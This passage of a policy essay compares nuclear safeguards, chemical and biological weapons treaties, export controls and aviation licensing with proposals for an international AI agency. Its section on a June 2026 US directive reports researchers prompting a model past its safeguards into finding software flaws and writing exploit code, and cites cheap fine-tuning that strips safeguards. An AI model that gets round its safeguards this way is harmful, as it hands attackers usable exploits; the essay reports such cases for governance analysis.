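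At first the agency could check only what states put under its supervision, usually as a condition of receiving equipment or fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly widened the agency's reach. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept checks on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian technology, and the five states that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

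In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025). States without nuclear weapons have to declare everything, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for safeguards. The IAEA's yearly conclusion about those five therefore covers only "selected facilities" (Nuclear Engineering International).

### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the building, partly to make sure that nobody can take material out by an undeclared route.

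Operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse does. For each area of a plant, the agency calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 88 kg, then either 2 kg is missing or a measurement is wrong. If the plutonium is in sealed containers, inspectors can find out which by counting them. Measurement error matters much more in a plant that dissolves spent fuel. A large plant of this kind can separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kg.

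The agency judges whether a gap is serious by comparing it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The 80 kg error at the large plant would be ten significant quantities of plutonium, so accounting alone cannot rule out a theft there.

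Seals and cameras partly address that weakness. Inspectors seal containers so they can later tell if someone has opened them, and cameras record movements in places such as spent-fuel ponds. Inspectors return to check the seals, count items, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books. They must visit often enough to catch a diversion before the state can use the material. For a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a diversion within one month.

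If the evidence is inconsistent, the agency asks the state for an explanation and the director general reports to the Board. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The only penalties the Board itself can impose are cutting off the agency's help and suspending a member's rights. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. These members are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

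The agency does all this with a fairly small staff. According to the IAEA's bulletin, its safeguards department has about 870 people, around 275 of whom regularly inspect sites. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and somewhat more than a third of that goes to safeguards. The safeguards money pays for inspections, but the IAEA depends heavily on extra contributions from member states to develop new equipment and methods.

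### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the declared material was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much stronger powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. The earlier inspectors had little means of finding activities that Iraq had not declared.

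The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on more activities, including uranium mining, research that involves no nuclear material, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors get access to more places at short notice, sometimes two hours, and can take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but adopting one is voluntary. Iran applied the protocol for a few years from 2003, resumed in 2016, and stopped again in 2021.

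When inspectors find that a state's declaration is false, the state can leave the NPT, as North Korea did. North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992 and said it had separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of their samples showed that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it had left the treaty.

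The NPT allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the state itself judges whether they do. The IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. No IAEA inspector has worked there since 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return among the agency's tasks.

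### Iran

Iran has stayed in the treaty, so its case is a test of what the agency can do about a member that does not cooperate. The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

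On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. It estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is the basis for the figure of ten potential weapons in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the agency believes that more than 200 kg is at one site.

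Several attempts to restore inspections have failed. Iran agreed on procedures with the agency in Cairo in September 2025, then declared the agreement void in November, according to the Persian text of an agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The UN sanctions had returned in the meantime. A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)), but Iran still did not open the bombed sites.

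The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Article XII of the statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline, and the Board had put off reporting Iran three times (ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026)). Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto sanctions. In Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour consider action by the Council unlikely. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto on punishment so that no country could block it in this way, but the Soviet Union would not join a system without the veto.

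In November the agency told the Board that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This is not a finding that Iran is building a bomb. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access.

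Iran's ambassador to the agency says that safe access is "materially impossible" after the strikes. On 29 November the country's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added the political objection that the agency cannot demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Damage might keep inspectors out of a collapsed hall, but it does not explain why Iran has sent no updated account of its uranium. A plausible reason is that Israel and the United States could also use an accurate declaration to choose targets. Safeguards depend on a state believing that it is safer to declare its material than to hide it, and the strikes have made that harder to believe.

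### Who licenses a reactor

National regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain, decide whether a power reactor is safe enough to build and grant its licence. The IAEA publishes safety standards and organises reviews by experts from other countries, but it does not license reactors. Two regulators can examine the same design and ask for different changes. When the French company EDF brought its EPR reactor to Britain, the British regulator required a back-up safety system that did not rely on computers.

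Such differences are expensive for makers of small modular reactors, who hope to build many identical units in factories. In 2022 the agency started the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative to help them. Regulators in the initiative have worked on sharing information, reviewing a design jointly before any formal application, and using another country's review, but each authority still reaches its own decision.

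Canada and the United States have gone further in practice. Their regulators jointly reviewed parts of one small reactor design, the BWRX-300. Canada licensed construction of the first one in April 2025, and a month later the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to the American regulator for a separate permit to build its own. Almost seventy years after the IAEA was founded, a few willing countries use common tests and share evidence when licensing reactors, but they do not recognise each other's licences. National regulators remain liable to their own public for an accident, even when a foreign regulator has reviewed the reactor.

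### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority. The authority could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed them. It would focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

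The IAEA can inspect reactors, but it cannot limit how many a company runs. In that respect, OpenAI's proposal resembles the licensing authority proposed in 1946 more than it resembles the IAEA, which it names as its model. Some later proposals are closer still to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes Ian Hogarth's "island", a secure international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to work on superintelligence. Inspectors would look for unauthorised projects elsewhere, and the existence of one would itself be a violation, as with unauthorised enrichment plants under the 1946 plan.

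Most versions are less ambitious. They combine safety standards with some form of monitoring and a promise to share the benefits of AI, and some would track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks such a body would need access to the largest data centres and to information about who buys chips. It would also need enough credibility for governments that distrust each other to accept its account of the facts. Writing during the bombing of Iran, he points out that the IAEA arguably had both access and credibility. Its main findings, which few people disputed, did not prevent a war.

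### Which inspection tools might carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which of the IAEA's working methods could transfer to AI, but not whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. She takes 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware. She considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start, and she discusses three in detail.

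She rates a database of public information highest. The agency's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the tags. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

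Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states send the agency more information than their agreements require, such as extra trade data, or report more often. AI developers already do something similar with system cards, and could add incident reports or detailed results from tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Companies would have to agree to this, though she thinks the threat of legislation would encourage them.

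She gives hardware inventories a low rating. A nuclear facility has to list all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency uses the list to calculate the material balance. A data centre could file a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment, but no organisation has the legal power to demand one.

The ratings measure how easily a tool could be started, and the tools that are easy to start are also easy to evade. A public database will contain little about secret projects, and voluntary reports come only from companies willing to make them. Krawec attributes the agency's success to comparing what states declare with what inspectors collect and with all other available information. Public information and voluntary reports would supply two of these three kinds of information. Without inspections there would be little to check them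 against, and Iraq deceived the agency even with inspections. Krawec recommends starting with research on verification, perhaps under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This would at least prepare methods before a treaty needs them.

### Software, companies and disagreement about the danger

The main technical objection is that software can be copied at almost no cost. Removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Changing the copy is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. An accounting system modelled on those for nuclear material would detect neither the copying nor the change.

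Critics also object that private companies develop AI, while the IAEA deals with states. This objection is weaker, because private companies run many nuclear power stations, and the state collects their records and answers to the agency for them. A government could do the same with AI companies. Getting the necessary governments to agree would be harder. The United States and China let the IAEA see only selected civilian facilities. Most frontier AI developers are in these two countries, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect them less thoroughly than the few developers elsewhere.

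Wasil argues that Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the risk of nuclear weapons obvious to everyone, whereas experts still dispute whether and when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Agreement on the danger would help, but it was not enough to secure a deal in 1946. The American and Soviet governments both understood what the bomb could do, yet they did not open the NPT for signature until 1968.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison despite these differences. She argues that studying why a nuclear method would fail for AI is useful in itself, and that the radical plans of 1946 show that governments will sometimes consider ideas that would normally seem naive. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to copy the IAEA.

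### Counting chips instead of models

Defenders of an IAEA for AI have a stronger reply to the copying problem, which is to track chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and they are physical objects that few companies can make. Brundage thinks the supply chain would be easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines it needs. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%.

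Smuggling limits how well this would work, but the limits may be tolerable. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. If each performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about two months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than three years to complete a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the hypothetical Californian company's model. An agency could therefore miss a shipment like this and still have a good chance of noticing a frontier project, which would need many such shipments and a great deal of electricity. It would have little hope of noticing someone adapting a smaller model that is already public.

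A list of data centres could also endanger the state that files it. Hatz describes a strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect rival powers to threaten to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure to deter the pursuit of superintelligence. A government that took such threats seriously would have the same reason as Iran to withhold an accurate inventory. Confidentiality would help only if the government trusted the agency's staff and computers not to leak the list.

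Even an accurate inventory of chips would not show what they were computing, so inspectors would need other methods to verify that. Brundage expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to follow and the hundred largest much harder. Inspectors might also miss that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up research. The 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy after a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, although others could take months. An inspector who arrives within a month would be too late for the fast ones. Brundage suggests AI auditors might watch continuously, but he does not think anyone yet knows which risks they could detect.

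## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls

Nuclear inspectors keep track of a few rare materials. Chemical weapons are harder to police, because ordinary companies make and use many of the ingredients. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit private factories. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Both treaties deal with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful uses. So do export controls, which the United States already applies to AI.

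### Inspecting private factories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 member states. Any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what companies must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit.

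| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin | 100 g for most research laboratories | Every declared site | Banned |
| Schedule 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Banned since 2000 |
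| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Only with a certificate of peaceful use |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some | 200 tonnes | No special rule |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection threshold for most listed chemicals is about ten times the declaration threshold, according to *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). A company that makes three tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it but gets no routine inspections. A law on frontier AI could likewise set a lower compute threshold for reporting and a higher one for inspection.

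The OPCW's member states, not the OPCW itself, license companies under their own laws. The OPCW checks what each state has declared. In Britain, anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most toxic chemicals needs a government licence, and officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996*.

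Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 of nearly 5,000 eligible industrial sites a year. That averages about one visit per site every twenty years, although inspectors go to Schedule 2 plants much more often. These plants get 48 hours' notice. Inspectors compare the company's records with the declaration, tour the plant and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Companies worried that chemical weapons inspections would expose their trade secrets. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* puts this first among American firms' concerns, ahead of legal liability, trade limits and cost. In response, the treaty requires inspectors to ask only for the information they need and to keep it confidential. They can also analyse samples at the plant with software that reports only matches to chemicals relevant to the treaty. AI developers have similar worries about their model weights and training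 methods. A comparable test for AI would show whether a developer had broken a rule and reveal nothing else about the model.

The ban on trade with non-members gave chemical companies a reason to support the treaty. The American industry association estimated that staying out could put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have still not joined. The ban sets a condition for market access that applies to whole countries, an idea taken up in the proposal for an International AI Organization.

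### The inspection that nobody has requested

The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site.

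No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the violation, would be embarrassed if the team found nothing, and could face a demand for an inspection in return. A guilty state could also use the 108 hours before it must grant access to clean up. The OPCW's own staff cannot request an inspection, and its director-general reminded the Council in October 2025 that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025). If an AI treaty also left such requests to governments, its strongest inspection power might go unused too.

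### Stockpiles, Syria and Russia

OPCW members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations wrote for a student conference. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the whole declared stockpile, and no other disarmament treaty has achieved as much for an entire class of weapons.

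The figure leaves out anything states hid. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. Its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for another sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The next year OPCW members, who have no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15. They could not impose UN sanctions, because Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

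More evidence emerged after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Its former chemical weapons experts told the new authorities about a site holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, and inspectors visited it in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In March 2026, the Security Council heard that Syria may also have been required to declare at least two of the sites inspectors visited in 2025, but that fighting in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)). As in Iraq, inspectors learned much more after the government that had deceived them lost its power to obstruct them.

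Russia destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes by 2017. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW has since tested samples from the front and found a riot-control gas, which the treaty bans in warfare. It did not say who had used the gas. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in a vote in November 2023 and faces American sanctions, but Wasil notes that the American accusation led to no official OPCW investigation.

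### Why biology has no inspectors

Counting stocks works poorly for biological weapons, because a state can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme that violated it. Other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors.

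In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 210 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some of their vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations at a member's request.

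American drug companies opposed the random visits. A drug company's trade secret can be the microbe it uses and the conditions for growing it, and an inspector could take a sample of the microbe away on a swab. The companies also feared that the public would see a visit as a sign of guilt. They were more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting could fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, would expose biodefence and business secrets, and would weaken export controls, which some developing countries wanted members to stop applying to one another. The objection about cheats was serious, since inspectors visiting a declared vaccine plant would learn little about a hidden laboratory. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would at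 least make cheating harder and give states a way to settle suspicions, and European governments wanted to continue. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office of a few people. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The UN secretary-general can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. Experts rehearsed such an investigation in Berlin in 2022, using an invented outbreak of plague (IDSA, 2025). This mechanism covers only the use of a weapon, so it comes too late to prevent an attack. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

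Frontier AI is closer to biology than to chemistry in two respects that mattered in 2001. Model weights are easy to copy, and inspectors would want to examine a company's most valuable secret. The chemical industry accepted inspectors partly because poison gas was not its business, whereas AI developers would have to open their main product to inspection.

### Export-control clubs

Governments can also control a technology by agreeing not to sell it to certain buyers. The main group for this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 and which now has 42 members. It is not a treaty. Members agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence and put the list into their own laws, but each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Members tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but none can block another's sale.

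Members can change the list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments complained that it was blocking most additions. They could not expel it, since that would also take consensus, so several of them wrote matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment into their national laws. In September 2024 the United States began to waive its licence requirement for these goods when the destination country had equivalent controls, a limited form of recognition. The EU added the blocked items to its list a year later. The smaller group can act faster, but it has no agreed membership or rules.

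Neither China nor Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, has ever belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States therefore acted alone when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Its foreign direct product rule can require an American licence for chips made abroad with American technology, so the restrictions also bind TSMC.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to remote access

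In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), 18 allies faced effectively no limits. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. Elsewhere, a data-centre company could qualify for up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027 if it met security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the first American control of that kind.

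The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, used to refuse sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China by default, but now decides case by case.

In November 2026 BIS also tightened controls on Chinese companies renting American chips in third countries, which the older rules did not clearly cover. Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would take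 about a year to reach the EU's compute threshold. The limit therefore allows small projects but makes frontier training difficult.

The control can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre's customers change (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Exporters must get information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not supply enough, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. About 40 countries already faced that requirement (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)).

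The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). By then the Commerce Department had shown it could restrict a model without a published rule.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use, while a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several flaws and, in one case, writing code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

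On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but it did mention a risk of military intelligence users in China or Russia getting the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The letter led to the 18-day shutdown of both models for all users.

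Lutnick relied on a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies, a power the department had never used this way. Export lawyers told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how people use these models, so the order might not have survived in court. Anthropic complied, and no court tested the order.

Two weeks later the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

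It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic says that weaker models, including other companies' models, found the same flaws and wrote the same code. That evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position. In favour of intervening, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says that if users could easily get round Fable's safeguards, the risk might be large enough for a government to act on in any other industry. The government has not published its own assessment.

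The procedure was weak, however serious the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that such letters to individual companies do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licences do (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process. Kessler also said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order. The order's reviews are officially voluntary, but after those 18 days a developer may not feel free to decline one.

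### Safety conditions on an export licence

Export licences can carry detailed conditions. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter selling H200s to China must show that the buyer screens its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). These conditions protect America's supply of chips and its lead over China, but they do not cover what model the buyer will train or whether that model will be safe.

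BIS could add such a condition, for example by requiring a foreign data centre to report training runs above a compute threshold, or to rent chips only to developers that let an AI safety institute test their models. Buyers who badly need the chips would probably agree. Checking that they complied would be harder, because BIS has few officers abroad and needs the host government's cooperation to visit a site.

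A bigger weakness is that export law applies only to foreigners. Even a careless American company can train a frontier model in Texas without an export licence. The June order left Americans legally free to use a model that the government considered too dangerous for foreigners. Conditions also last only as long as the supplier wants them to. American policy on AI chips changed direction several times in two years, and when Trump agreed to H200 sales to China, he asked for 25% of the proceeds. Strict conditions would give buyers a reason to switch to Chinese chips or freely available Chinese models.

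Other governments have objected most to having no say in the American controls. The AI Diffusion Rule put only ten of the EU's 27 members in its favoured group, and the European Commission replied that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. China calls the controls an abuse. In October 2025 it showed that a country controlling a different part of the supply chain can use the same tool, when it announced its own licence requirements for foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year after a deal with Washington.

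Malaysia has been more cooperative. Its trade minister said shortly before the November rule that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States can encourage such steps, since it says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. But the disclosures would go to Malaysia's government, which could use them for its own safety rules.

The June order showed how a country that mainly uses AI depends on one supplier's rules. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order made no exception for British users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies' cyber capabilities suffered while the models were off. Biometric Update reports that by late November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration calling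 for UN negotiations. The legislators complain that their governments are building AI into public services and critical infrastructure without any say over how companies build or release it.

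## Aircraft and medicines: how licences came to be accepted abroad

Under mutual recognition of licences, an airliner from France can land in Tokyo with a French safety certificate and a crew holding French licences, and Japan does not test either again. The maker of a French medicine needs a separate licence from Japan's regulator, but a common application file lets it submit mostly the same documents. Both arrangements have lasted for decades.

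### The Chicago Convention

In late 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to agree rules for civil flying after the war. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, a dispute over routes and fares nearly overshadowed the result. The United States led the world in aircraft production and wanted airlines to be free to expand. Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Neither side prevailed, and the convention left these matters to deals between pairs of governments. Countries still disagree about such matters, and in November 2026 they were due to negotiate reforms to aviation's economic rules at the first world conference on the subject since 2013, according to ABC Color's *La OACI pide renovar el transporte aéreo mundial* (2026).

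Technical rules were easier to agree on, because every country's aircraft needed weather reports and air traffic control. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. A council of 36 member states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. The standards fill 19 annexes, and national regulators put them into their own law and issue the licences.

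Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention (FCDO, 1953), a state must recognise an aircraft's safety certificate and its crew's licences if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A country can depart from a standard, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO then tells the other members.

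If country A certifies an airliner whose emergency exits fall short of an ICAO standard, Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention require A to list the shortfall on the certificate, and the aircraft can enter country B only with B's permission. A can still use a lower standard at home, but it cannot count on other countries to accept the aircraft.

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention covers foreign aircraft that fly in and out of a country. It does not oblige Japan, for example, to let its own airlines buy and register a French model. The importing country's regulator first "validates" the design approval issued by the maker's home regulator. Bilateral agreements, such as the one in force between the United States and the EU since 2011, set out how much the importing regulator checks for itself.

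### Who checks the regulators

For decades after the 1944 Chicago conference, nobody systematically checked whether countries met the minimum. In January 1990 an airliner from Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and Americans began to ask how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised foreign airlines. The FAA started assessing foreign regulators in 1992, and ICAO launched compulsory audits of its members in January 1999.

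ICAO's auditors work through a list of questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing and inspections. The list had 790 questions in the edition they used until 2025. The score is simple:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

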